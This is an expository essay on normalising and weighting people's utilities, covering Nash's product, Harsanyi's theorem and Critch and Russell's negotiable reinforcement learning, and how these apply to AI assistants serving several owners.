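Peitler and Schlag borrow an example that gives another reason to favor the wide set. Someone must choose between two plans for five children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. On a scale calculated from these two plans alone, an extra toy counts as much as a life, and the first plan wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers outcomes in which one of the other children dies, and a toy matters to each of them a thousandth as much as staying alive, the first plan scores 4 and the cure scores 4.996.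 Widening the set also works for Ben's medicine, provided the set includes an outcome in which Ann goes without something equally vital.

A wide set also causes problems. If Ann dreams of something worth 100 to her and nothing is ever worth more than 10 to Ben, each of her everyday gains counts a tenth as much as his. Peitler and Schlag also warn that a planner who can handpick the relevant outcomes could justify nearly any decision. A designer who wanted Y, for example, would only have to add an outcome that Ann would love and Ben wouldn't care about. So the set should be chosen before anyone knows which decisions will come up. Even then, a person may have no best outcome to put at 1. Someone who always prefers more money has one only if the set includes a largest possible income.

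### Equal variance

Another normalisation uses all the outcomes in the set, not just the best and worst. It scales utilities so that each person's have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from that person's mean. This treats a typical option as making the same amount of difference to everyone.

Suppose the assistant lists ten holidays. Ann likes one and Ben likes five, and each is indifferent among the rest. On the 0-to-1 scale, a holiday they like is worth 1 to each of them. The variance of Ann's numbers is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.3. Ben's variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so his standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each person's numbers by their standard deviation makes a liked holiday worth about 3.3 to Ann and 2 to Ben. With equal weights, the assistant therefore books Ann's favourite even if Ben doesn't like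 it.

This has some appeal, because Ben is easy to please and will often get a holiday he likes without any help from the rule. But the result depends on how the travel agent lists the options. If Ann's one favourite is a mountain resort with five hotels, and the agent lists each hotel separately, there are fourteen options. Ann and Ben now like five each, so her advantage disappears. Duplicates don't affect the 0-to-1 scale. To use equal variance, a designer needs a defensible way to decide how much each possibility counts, such as how likely it is to be on offer.

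### Equal value at the poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber were concerned with differences in people's attitudes to risk. Their own normalisation applies when what is shared is income or another general measure of resources. They pick a poverty line and scale everyone's utility function so that, at that line, everyone would have the same utility and benefit equally from a little extra income. Equal weights therefore mean that a small gain counts the same for anyone at the poverty line.

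Suppose the line is 10 pounds a day. Ann's utility rises with the logarithm of her daily income c, and Ben's rises with the square root of his, so Ann is the more cautious. After scaling, Ann's utility is 10 log(c/10) and Ben's is 2√(10c) − 20. Both are 0 at the line, where an extra pound a day adds about 1 unit to either person's utility.

| Daily income | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Value of a little more to Ann, per pound | Value of a little more to Ben, per pound |
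|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pounds | −6.9 | −5.9 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 pounds | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 pounds | 6.9 | 8.3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Anyone below the poverty line has priority over anyone above it. With 15 pounds to divide, the sum is largest when Ann gets about 8.2 and Ben 6.8. With 40 pounds, Ann gets about 15.6 and Ben 24.4. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove more generally that, when people are averse to risk, the rule brings everyone above the line if there is enough to do so and otherwise leaves nobody above it.

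The 0-to-1 rule can do the opposite. Suppose we set the utility of no income at 0 and the utility of the poverty line at 1, as the philosopher Matthew Adler has proposed. If Ann's utility rises with the fourth root of her income and Ben's with the square root, an extra pound near the line is worth half as much to Ann as to Ben, so Ben would have priority even if he were slightly above the line and Ann slightly below it. A very cautious person's utility rises steeply at first and is nearly flat by the time it reaches 1.

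In the table, Ann is worse off than Ben at every income except 10 pounds. Fleurbaey and Zuber intend this because they regard risk aversion as a burden, and they show that a principle based on this view leads to their normalisation even without assuming that everybody is averse to risk. The principle is questionable, because Ann might be a contented person who just doesn't like gambling. The rule also needs something everyone wants more of. Holidays and errands have no poverty line, but a designer could choose an ordinary week as the baseline and treat a few extra minutes of the assistant's time as equally valuable to Ann and Ben.

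### Nash's product as an ethical rule

All these rules fix a unit for each person's gains and then add the gains. Multiplying them instead requires no unit, because doubling Ann's gains doubles the product for every policy and so doesn't change the ranking. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, used this to turn Nash's formula into an ethical rule that doesn't involve bargaining. They measured gains from an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everyone, and derived the rule from conditions they thought a reasonable judgement of social welfare should meet.

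Under the product, equal percentage increases in two people's gains are equally good. For example, raising Ann's gain by 10 per cent is as good as raising Ben's by 10 per cent, however large those gains already are.

Moving the zero can greatly change what Nash's rule recommends. Sen's worker, whose day's work is worth 100 pounds to her employer, got 66 pounds under the rule when she could get 36 elsewhere, and 33 pounds when she could get nothing elsewhere. If we instead measure both people's utilities from destitution, the wage she could get elsewhere no longer matters, but the employer's other income does. If the employer has M pounds a day from other sources, the product of their utilities is (M + 100 − wage) × √wage, which is largest when the wage is (M + 100)/3. An employer with no other income still pays 33 pounds, but one with another 200 pounds a day pays 100 pounds, the full value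 of the work. The rule now redistributes from rich to poor instead of rewarding bargaining power.

Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that a tiny change for someone very badly off could outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, the rule accepts cutting Ben's gain over the origin from 10 to 5.1 in order to raise Ann's from 0.01 to 0.02, because the product of their gains still rises. Even if people near the origin deserve strong priority, as a defender could say, the rule puts no limit on that priority. It grows as the origin moves closer to Ann's position, so a small error in placing the origin could lead the rule to take away nearly half of Ben's gain. Ng also cited Harsanyi's reasoning about risk as grounds for adding welfare instead of multiplying it.

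The product can also supply weights. *The Problem of "Utility Weights" in Group Preference Aggregation* (*Operations Research*, 1980) examines how much relative weight to give the parties affected by a group decision, and relates its answer to the bargaining theory of Nash and Harsanyi. In that theory, when the exponents are equal, each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain. A designer can calculate these weights without judging whether Ann feels things more deeply than Ben.

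### Scales on which the sum and the equal split agree

If we use those weights to rescale everyone's gains, Nash's outcome gives the largest total gain and also gives everyone the same gain. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, credits this result to Harsanyi in 1959 and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley in 1969. Harsanyi used it again in 1963, and the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant relied on it in 2022.

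The proof works for any number of people, n. Divide each person's gains by what that person gains at Nash's outcome, so that everyone's gain there is 1 and the total is n. The proof of Nash's theorem showed that for two people no available total then exceeds 2, and the same lottery argument extends to n people. If the assistant chooses an outcome with gains x₁ to xₙ with a small probability t and Nash's outcome otherwise, the product of the expected gains is

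1 + t(x₁ + … + xₙ − n) + terms in t² and higher.

If the total were above n, this would exceed 1 for a small enough t, but 1 is the largest available product. So no available total exceeds n. Nash's outcome is therefore also the best equal split, since giving everyone more than 1 would take the total above n.

No other outcome has this property. Suppose that on some scales an outcome gives each of n people the same gain g and also has the largest total, ng. The product of n positive numbers is never more than their average raised to the power n. (For two people, xy is at most ((x + y)/2)² because the difference between them is ((x − y)/2)², which is never negative.) The average gain in every available outcome is at most g, so the product is at most gⁿ. The equal-gain outcome reaches gⁿ, so it has the largest product on these scales and on any others.

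For example, when Ann's fallback is 3.5, Nash's outcome of (8, 6) has a total of 2 on these scales. The policy at (7.07, 7.07) gives Ann 0.79 and Ben 1.18, for a total of 1.97.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, used this double property as a test, accepting an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of people's utilities made it both equitable and efficient. Rachmilevitch explains the method for two people by imagining that they could transfer utility to each other. If Ann's and Ben's units count equally, the largest total is 14.14, which is 10.64 more than their fallbacks, so each should gain 5.32. That would leave them at (8.82, 5.32), which the assistant can't provide. With weights of 4 and 3, the largest weighted total is 50 and the weighted fallbacks total 14. Each person should gain half the difference, or 18 weighted units, which is 4.5 for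 Ann and 6 for Ben. That brings them to (8, 6), which the assistant can provide without any transfer.

*Rawls, edgeworth, shapley, nash* (Yaari, 1981) discusses the four together as theories of distributive justice. On these scales, Nash's outcome gives both the largest total and equal gains, but the scales came from that outcome, so they can't be evidence that it is fair. If Ben complains about (8, 6), the assistant can tell him that he and Ann have gained equally, but he can answer that this is true only because the assistant divided by the gains it was trying to defend.

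Changing Ann's fallback shows the circularity. When she has no fallback, one of her units counts the same as one of Ben's. It counts for 1.33 of his when her fallback is 3.5, and for 2.6 when it is 8. Her tastes and needs are the same in all three cases. Any independent way of comparing their units, such as Harsanyi's matching of levels or the 0-to-1 scale, would give the same result whether or not she had found another assistant.

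Still, Nash's outcome is the only point on the frontier that has the largest total and gives equal gains on the same scales. For any other point, we can find scales that meet each condition, but they are different scales. With no fallbacks, the policy at (9, 4.36) has the largest total if one of Ann's units counts for 2.06 of Ben's, but it gives them equal gains if one of her units counts for 0.48 of his. In the version of *Utility comparison and the theory of games* printed in 1988, Shapley calls the comparison of utilities a derivative concept, implicit in the solution. That reasonably describes what bargainers' behaviour implies about their exchange rate, but Harsanyi's judge needs to know the exchange rate before choosing.

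### Between the largest total and the equal split

We can compare Nash's outcome with those of the other two rules if something outside the bargain has fixed the scales. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that this comparison mixes two traditions. Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's use utilities as numbers with no meaning beyond a person's own choices. The sum and the equal split require the numbers to mean something more, such as how much people are willing to pay.

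For two people, Nash's outcome always lies between the outcome with the largest total and the one with equal gains. The person who gains less under Nash's rule has the larger implied weight, so giving both people equal weights would make that person worse off, and equalising the gains would make them better off. With Ann's fallback at 3.5, the largest total is at (7.07, 7.07), Nash's outcome is (8, 6) and the outcome with equal gains is about (8.6, 5.1).

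X. Cao showed in 1982 that Nash's outcome also lies between the 0-to-1 sum and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* (2016) repeats this result, then tightens the bounds. The three rules respond very differently when the provider withdraws every policy worth more than 8 to Ann and neither person has a fallback.

| Rule | Outcome before the limit | Outcome after the limit |
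|---|---|---|
| Sum on 0-to-1 scales, recalculated | (7.07, 7.07) | (7.8, 6.2) |
| Nash | (7.07, 7.07) | (7.07, 7.07) |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | (7.07, 7.07) | (6.2, 7.8) |

The limit lowers Ann's best outcome from 10 to 8. The 0-to-1 rule then divides her numbers by 8 instead of 10, which favours her because each of her units counts for more. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule works against her, because it aims to give each person the same fraction of their best outcome, and the same fraction of 8 is fewer units than of 10.

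Rachmilevitch argued in his 2014 paper that Nash's outcome leans towards maximising the sum of the two utilities rather than the smaller one. He compared it with a halfway rule that maximises the average of the sum and the smaller utility, on 0-to-1 scales with the disagreement point at 0. This rule counts a unit for the worse-off person twice as much as a unit for the other. If the utilities are rescaled so that both people gain 1 under Nash's rule, no possible total exceeds 2. Neither person could therefore have gained more than 2, so each gets at least half of their maximum. On the 0-to-1 scales, both gains are then between 0.5 and 1, so the weights implied by Nash's rule differ by a factor of 2 at most. Nash's outcome is therefore at least as close to the sum-maximising outcome as the halfway rule's is.

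This doesn't mean that it is nearer the sum in ordinary distance. In the example with the limit, the halfway rule picks the same policy as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and Nash's outcome is at the midpoint of the arc between that policy and the sum's policy.

Rachmilevitch qualified the claim in 2023, using a different midpoint. When two people divide a pie, a little more pie raises each person's utility by some proportion of the utility they already have. Nash's division makes this proportional rate the same for both. In Rachmilevitch's sense, the division is closer to the sum if the rate is below 1 and closer to the equal split if it is above 1. If Ann's utility is her share raised to the power 0.3 and Ben's is his raised to the power 0.5, the rate is 0.8 and Nash's division is closer to the sum. With powers of 0.6 and 0.8, the rate is 1.4 and the division is closer to the equal split.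 But the model counts the pie as one unit. If we counted it as ten slices, the second rate would be 0.14 and the result would change. Any answer to which rule Nash's outcome is nearer to probably depends on a convention of this kind.

With three people, Nash's outcome need not lie between the outcomes of maximising the sum and equalising the gains. Suppose the assistant has one hour to divide, and the whole hour is worth 10 to Ann, 6 to Ben and 1 to a third person, Cat, with shorter times worth proportionally less. Maximising the sum gives Ann the entire hour. Equalising the gains leaves everybody with about 0.8, which takes 47 minutes for Cat because she gains so little from each minute. Nash's rule gives them 20 minutes each. Ben gains 2 from his 20 minutes, compared with nothing under the sum and about 0.8 under equal gains. The 0-to-1 sum can't choose between divisions here, because it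 makes the hour worth 1 to each person, so every division has the same total.

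## 2013 to 2019: AI systems with several owners

A 2013 essay on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, replaced Harsanyi's impartial human judge with an AI. The essay, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, concerns "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. People might still disagree, so the AI would need a way to combine their preferences. The essay argues that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, because any other method could lead it to a choice that is worse for everyone.

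### One machine for everybody

The argument adapts Harsanyi's aggregation theorem by replacing the group with the AI. The AI has to respect unanimity only when everyone prefers one option to another, and there must be at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way.

Neither condition covers indifference, so the author had to prove that the AI is indifferent whenever everyone else is. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. If we mix a tiny chance of something everybody wants into A, and the same chance of something everybody likes less into B, everybody prefers the first mixture, so the AI must prefer it too. But a small enough chance would not reverse the AI's preference for B, so the AI cannot have preferred B.

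The author was mainly arguing against people who want the AI to value equality for its own sake. An example from the comments shows how this could lower the expected value for everyone. Policy X is worth 0 to Ann and 4 to Ben, policy Y is worth 1 to each, and policy Z is worth 4 to Ann and 0 to Ben. A coin toss determines whether the AI must choose between X and Y or between Y and Z. If it always protects the worse-off person, it picks Y in either case, and each person's expected value is 1. If it maximises the sum, it picks X in the first case and Z in the second, and each person's expected value is 2.

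Nash's product does just as badly here if the assistant applies it separately to each decision, because Y has a product of 1 and the other policies have a product of 0. But if the assistant chooses a whole plan before the coin toss, the plan that picks X or Z gives each person an expected 2, so it ranks highest under both Nash's product and a rule that protects the worse-off person. The example therefore counts against making such choices one at a time, but an assistant that commits to a policy in advance can still use either rule.

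Other commenters found premises the author hadn't stated. If the AI counts everyone alive when it starts, people can gain influence by raising children who share their values, or by killing people who don't. The author responded by assuming a fixed population, but offered only crude guesses about who should belong to it. Another commenter raised the "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility than anyone else from the same resources. The author proposed giving it a small weight. The theorem allows that, but it also allows whoever builds the AI to give everybody else a small weight. Another commenter pointed out that most people with the skills and money to build such a machine think they deserve more than a seven-billionth share of the future.

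The longest exchange was about people who would do better without the AI. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that makes only paperclips leaves the second agent with nothing, so that agent would rather fight. Choosing between the two goals by a fair coin toss would satisfy both agents, but an AI that maximises a weighted sum never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results. The agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. One participant objected that the agents themselves would then have done all the work of compromising.

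Some commenters didn't think the AI should protect everyone's starting position, since freeing a kidnapper's victim leaves the kidnapper worse off. The reply was that anyone able to shut down the project needs a reason not to. The participants disagreed about whether the AI was meant to be an act of altruism or the result of a bargain, and Harsanyi's rule differs from Nash's in the same way.

### Sharing has to beat owning

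Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, started from the bargaining between parties who might share an AI. If two parties can't agree on its policy, each may get its own AI instead. That could mean conflict between domestic robots in a household, or a race between two countries to build military AI, with less time for either side to make its system safe. Critch argued that it is pointless to ask whose values a shared AI ought to serve if the parties never build it. On this view, the weights are terms of a contract, which each party will compare with what it could get alone.

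A contract can become more attractive to both parties if they disagree about the facts. Two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 can bet 100 dollars on it, and both will expect to profit. Critch and Russell showed that a machine shared by two principals must take such opportunities, or both will expect to do worse than they could have.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and getting none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares what colour it is.

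If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If a separate robot would be worth 22 to each of them, they would agree to share a robot that settles their bet on the color, but not one that always cuts the cake in half.

### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum, with a weight of r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's. Whatever the colour, giving the cake to Alice scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r).

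If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake, and each person gets 20. If r is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake and Bob gets 0. At exactly 2/3, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Alice, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Bob would never get more than half the cake, so he could expect at most 20. Likewise, Alice could expect at most 20 when r is 1/3 or less, so no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

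To find what works, we can apply the weights before anyone sees the cake. With starting weights w₁ for Alice and w₂ for Bob, the robot should choose the policy that maximises

w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility).

Each person works out their own expectation. Alice's is 0.9 times what she gets from a red cake plus 0.1 times what she gets from a green one, and for Bob the two probabilities are the other way round. If we collect everything that depends on what the robot does with a red cake, we get

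0.9w₁ × (Alice's utility from a red cake) + 0.1w₂ × (Bob's utility from a red cake).

So when the robot sees a red cake, it should multiply Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. If their weights started out equal, they are now in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so the robot should give it to Alice. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and the robot should give it to Bob.

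The general theorem covers any number of principals and any series of observations. At each step, a Pareto optimal machine multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. It then maximises the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated using that principal's own beliefs. If everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, so their ratios stay fixed, as in the aggregation theorem.

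The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The machine behaves as if a hidden coin, which Critch calls a fiction, had decided both how the world works and whose wishes are right. Evidence for Alice's view of the world is then also evidence that the machine should please Alice. A policy that ignored the principals' predictions would pass up a bet that both of them want, even though predicting the colour of a cake doesn't make anyone more deserving.

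The weights can change greatly over time. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days, as Ann expects, while Ben expects rain on 40 per cent. Every rainy day multiplies Ann's weight relative to Ben's by 1.5, and every dry day divides it by 1.5. After a hundred days, sixty of them rainy, her relative weight is about 3,300 times what it was at the start. The assistant now gives Ben's preferences almost no weight, even though his forecasts were only moderately wrong.

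### Two goals on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this in a small simulation. They modified FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that one move in five would take the agent to the wrong square. The researchers computed a policy that accounted for how the weights would shift, then ran it in each principal's version of the world.

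When the ice wasn't slippery, the agent first headed towards goal 2. Each successful move had probability 1 under the first principal's beliefs and 0.8 under the second's, so it raised the first principal's relative weight by a quarter. After eight successful moves, that relative weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

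A weight of zero stays at zero, whatever the agent observes afterwards. Anyone who joins such an agreement should therefore avoid being completely certain of anything, because they could lose all their influence after a single surprise.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect as the agent moved. At every step, they ran 100 simulations of what would happen next if that principal's beliefs were true. On the firm ice, the second principal remained optimistic until the agent turned, when the expected reward fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the first principal lost hope after one move. The researchers worried that a principal in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation.

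The simulation confirms that the method does what the theorem predicts on a small grid where the agent can see its exact position. It doesn't test whether people would agree to use such a machine. One referee, in the reviews the NIPS conference published in 2018, doubted that they would, because people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto optimal one that is unfair to them. The referee also thought people might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough.

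### Gaining from a false forecast

The cake example shows that people can still be tempted to cheat, although another referee liked the fact that the robot rewards accurate beliefs and thought this removed the temptation. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is still 90 per cent sure of red, tells the robot that she has no idea what colour the cake will be. Her weight is then multiplied by 0.5 whichever colour appears.

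If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, and Alice still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9. Halving the cake then scores 28, giving it all to Bob scores 27 and giving it all to Alice scores 15, so Alice gets half instead of nothing. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob's expectation drops from 27 to 18.

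Alice gains because she already expects to win if the cake is red, so she can use a false forecast to insure herself against green. The theorem assumes that each principal knows the other's beliefs, which would expose this lie, but a real machine would have to rely on what they report. Critch listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems. Alice might also exaggerate how well she could do without Bob to get a larger starting weight.

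### Where the starting weights come from

The theorem determines how the weights change but holds for any starting weights. Even a machine that serves Alice alone is Pareto optimal. The table shows what the robot does with the cake for each range of starting weights, when the two weights add to 1 and both people report their beliefs honestly.

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
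|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | Bob gets it | Bob gets it | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Halved | Bob gets it | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | Alice gets it | Bob gets it | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | Alice gets it | Halved | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | Alice gets it | Alice gets it | 30 | 0 |

In this example, starting weights of 4 to 1 in Alice's favour lead to the same policy as equal weights, so there is little point in haggling over small differences. Similarly, Nash's rule picks the policy worth (27, 27) if neither person has a fallback, and still picks it if Alice has one worth up to 21.

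At the boundaries between rows, the weights don't determine a single policy. When Alice's weight is exactly 9/11, the policies worth (27, 27) and (29, 18) tie, along with every lottery between them. If Bob could get 20 on his own, he would accept only the options that give him at least 20. Critch therefore wanted a method that aims for a particular pair of expected utilities instead of relying on weights alone.

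Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) compared several ways to choose the weights for agents in distant parts of the universe who can never communicate but who reason alike. If one of them decides to help the others, its decision is evidence that they will do the same. Oesterheld argued that, to benefit most from this, the agents should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions.

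The first option is for everyone to favour their own values somewhat. Suppose two agents each have one chance to take 10 for themselves or give 12 to the other, and each counts their own utility one and a half times. Each scores taking as 15 and giving as 12, so both take the 10. With equal weights, both would have given, and each would have received 12. Oesterheld was moderately confident that biased weights always cause agents to miss gains like this, though he had no proof.

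Harsanyi's equal weights need a common scale for everyone's utilities, such as 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects to that scale because some people would refuse to take part. A millionaire who joined a beggar in maximising the sum of their scaled utilities would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get very little back. Someone who cares mostly about a rare event might also refuse, because the scale shrinks their everyday gains.

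He preferred to start with weights that give everybody the same expected gain compared with no compromise. These might need adjusting so that those who contribute more resources gain more. He also thought scaling everyone's utilities to equal variance was promising, because the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt had shown that, under certain assumptions, only this scaling gives everyone the same voting power.

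Equal gains still require a common scale, but Oesterheld thought a mistake in choosing it would do less harm. A bad scale would divide the benefits unevenly, whereas the 0-to-1 sum could leave some people worse off than if they had stayed out. His rule is a weighted sum, like Harsanyi's, but its weights depend on what each person would have without an agreement, as in Nash's solution, so the millionaire keeps the advantage of being rich.

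Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) presents Harsanyi's theorem and his further view that an impersonal agent should weight everyone equally, then explains that the weights have to shift when people's beliefs differ. Equal weights suit a different kind of machine from Oesterheld's rule, which is designed for participants who can decline to join. His rule offers nothing to people who are affected by the machine but have no part in the deal, while equal weights would at least count them. If people's beliefs differ, though, the weights can be equal only at the start, and seeing one red cake can change them to 9 to 1.

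### After the bet is lost

If the robot finds a red cake, Bob gets nothing. He agreed to this only because he thought a red cake was unlikely. Critch and Russell noted that such contracts help only if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the machine has settled the bets.

Suppose either owner can switch off the robot after seeing the cake, and that each would then salvage a piece worth 5. An owner who was due to get nothing would switch it off, which would be Alice if the cake were green and Bob otherwise. Of the three ways to divide the cake, only cutting it in half gives both owners at least 5, so each would again get 20. Being able to switch off the robot therefore lowers each owner's expected payoff by 7.

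Someone can regret a good agreement even when nobody's forecast was wrong. Oesterheld imagined two agents who will share the output of a cake machine but don't know which flavour it makes. The first likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the reverse is true of the second. Each can send either one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other.

Suppose a cake is worth 2 to an agent in their favourite flavour and 1 in the other, and both flavours are equally likely. If both agents look after themselves, each expects 1.5. If they commit in advance to maximising the unweighted sum of their utilities, all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour more, and each expects 2.2. If they instead wait until they know the flavour and then choose new weights that make a cake count the same for both, each sends cake to the other and expects 1.8.

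Committing early is best for both, but if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the first agent gets nothing and would rather have acted only in their own interest. Oesterheld concluded that the agents should commit before they learn anything that could indicate who will gain.

For Alice and Bob, this would mean giving up the power to switch off the robot. That matters little when only a cake is involved, but with a powerful AI they would lose their means of stopping it if it malfunctioned. I see no reason to accept that risk for a better bet. A safer contract would limit how far the weights can move, so that the loser always has more to gain by staying, though the owners would give up some of the expected benefits.

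### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to an even split, but they can't both be right about the cake's colour. One of them will get 30 and the other 0, for a total of 30, while an even split would have given them a total of 40.

No single forecast makes the bet good for both. If the probability of red is p, Alice should expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, so at least one of them should expect 15 or less, which is worse than half a cake. A judge who counts them equally will therefore prefer to cut the cake, whatever the judge believes about its colour. Both owners will object, each because of a forecast that the other thinks is wrong.

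The question had come up on LessWrong in 2013, when a commenter mentioned research on groups whose members disagree about probabilities. Someone replied that a very capable AI could estimate the probabilities better than anyone else, so it should respect only the preferences that everyone would share if they knew what it knew. On that view, Alice and Bob's agreement would not count, because it would disappear once they both accepted the same forecast. The first commenter was unsure whether this settled the question, since the answer depends on what prior probabilities are and whether people share them.

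I think the answer depends on what the system is for. If Alice and Bob are two companies buying a system together, they know they disagree, and each has chosen to take the risk. A system that overruled them would be less attractive to both, and they might buy two separate ones instead. If the system acts for people who never negotiated anything, such as the residents of a city, their opposite forecasts are a poor reason to leave half of them with nothing.

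Some plans appeal to people with conflicting beliefs without being bets of this kind. In *Human Compatible*, Russell described a robot looking after two children. Alice wants to see a film and insists that it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and insists that it will be sunny. The robot promises them the film if it rains and the beach if it's sunny, and both are happy because each expects to get their way. An adult with no idea what the weather will be could also approve of this plan, since the beach is better in the sun than in the rain. A designer could use the same test for larger decisions and let the machine act on a disagreement only when both principals would also approve of the plan under some forecast they could share.

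## 2020 to 2025: The alignment debate over the Nash product

Critch left the owners of a shared AI to negotiate their own starting weights. From 2020, AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, debated whether the Nash product should set those weights instead. They argued mostly in essays and comments on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum.

A 2020 essay on the Alignment Forum argued that we can compare different people's utilities once we add an assumption. It aimed to correct both people who added up utilities as if the units already matched and people who concluded that nobody can compare one person's suffering with another's convenience. This left the question of which assumption to add, and two examples supported different answers.

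Suppose Ann and Ben have to agree on how to split a dollar, and they lose it if they fail. Each values money in proportion to the amount. If we weight their dollars equally, every split has the same total, so maximizing the total doesn't favor any split. If we weight them unequally, the person with the larger weight gets the whole dollar. Nash's rule gives each of them 50 cents.

Now suppose Ann can also destroy 20 dollars of Ben's money at no cost to herself. If they fail to agree, Ann gets nothing and Ben loses 20 dollars. Nash's rule gives Ann the whole dollar, because it already counts avoiding that loss as a gain of 20 dollars for Ben. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives her about 95 cents. The author wanted a method that would split the first dollar evenly without rewarding the threat, but did not have one. Animals would also do badly in such bargains, because they can harm people much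 less than people can harm them.

### Garrabrant's case for a default

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, took Nash's side and cheerfully described his essay as "mostly propaganda" for the bargaining solution. He imagined two people behind the veil of ignorance. One is a utilitarian, who wants the highest average utility. The other is an egalitarian, who wants the worst-off person to have as much as possible. Between them they need three pieces of information:

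- the chance of turning out to be each person,
- the zero of each person's utility scale,
- the unit of each person's utility scale.

The utilitarian needs the chances and the units, which are easy to confuse because the calculation uses only their product. The egalitarian needs the zeros and the units. Garrabrant thought he could make some progress on the chances and the zeros, but he had no idea how to find the units.

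Utilitarianism and egalitarianism both give bad results when the units of utility are badly chosen. Garrabrant illustrates this with Sesame Street characters. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of units from every cookie, the utilitarian gives him nearly everything. If Oscar the Grouch hates every possible world, so that his utility never rises above a tiny fraction of a unit, the egalitarian devotes nearly everything to making him slightly happier.

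Garrabrant's solution is to maximise the average logarithm of people's expected utilities, weighted by the chance of being each person. This is Nash's rule with the chances as exponents. Someone who expects to be Ann with probability 0.64 and Ben with probability 0.36 maximises 0.64 log a + 0.36 log b, which leads to (8, 6) on the quarter disc. The choice doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. The utilitarian and the egalitarian would both choose the same outcome if utilities were rescaled to be equal there. Garrabrant concluded that Nash's rule is a good default when we have no principled way to compare people, and that we might want it for fairness even when we have one.

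If an AI assistant has an hour to divide between collecting Ann's dry cleaning and fetching Ben's medicine, and each person's benefit is proportional to the time spent on their errand, Nash's rule gives them half an hour each. That is sensible if the assistant can't tell which errand matters more, but it is hard to see why it would be fair if the assistant can tell.

The chances also need an interpretation. Garrabrant rejected an equal chance for everyone because people "exist to different extents", especially people who may or may not be born. He treated the chances as closer to an empirical matter, like how likely you were to find yourself living a particular life. Ann and Ben both certainly exist, so it is unclear what could make their chances unequal. A designer who enters 0.64 for Ann and 0.36 for Ben has probably just decided that Ann should have more influence.

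### Objections from the readers

Anthony DiGiovanni objected in the comments that most utilitarians care about welfare, not whether people's goals succeed. If somebody kicks a puppy and you never find out, this may go against your goals without reducing your welfare. He imagined a world in which 99.99 per cent of agents want paperclips and feel nothing. He thought there may be a reason to make paperclips for them if they have as much power as everyone else, but not if they are all confined to a box. Garrabrant agreed that he should have specified preference utilitarianism. The example also separates two motives for using Nash's rule, since a bargain gives these agents a share because of their power, while an impartial judge would first ask whether they can be benefited.

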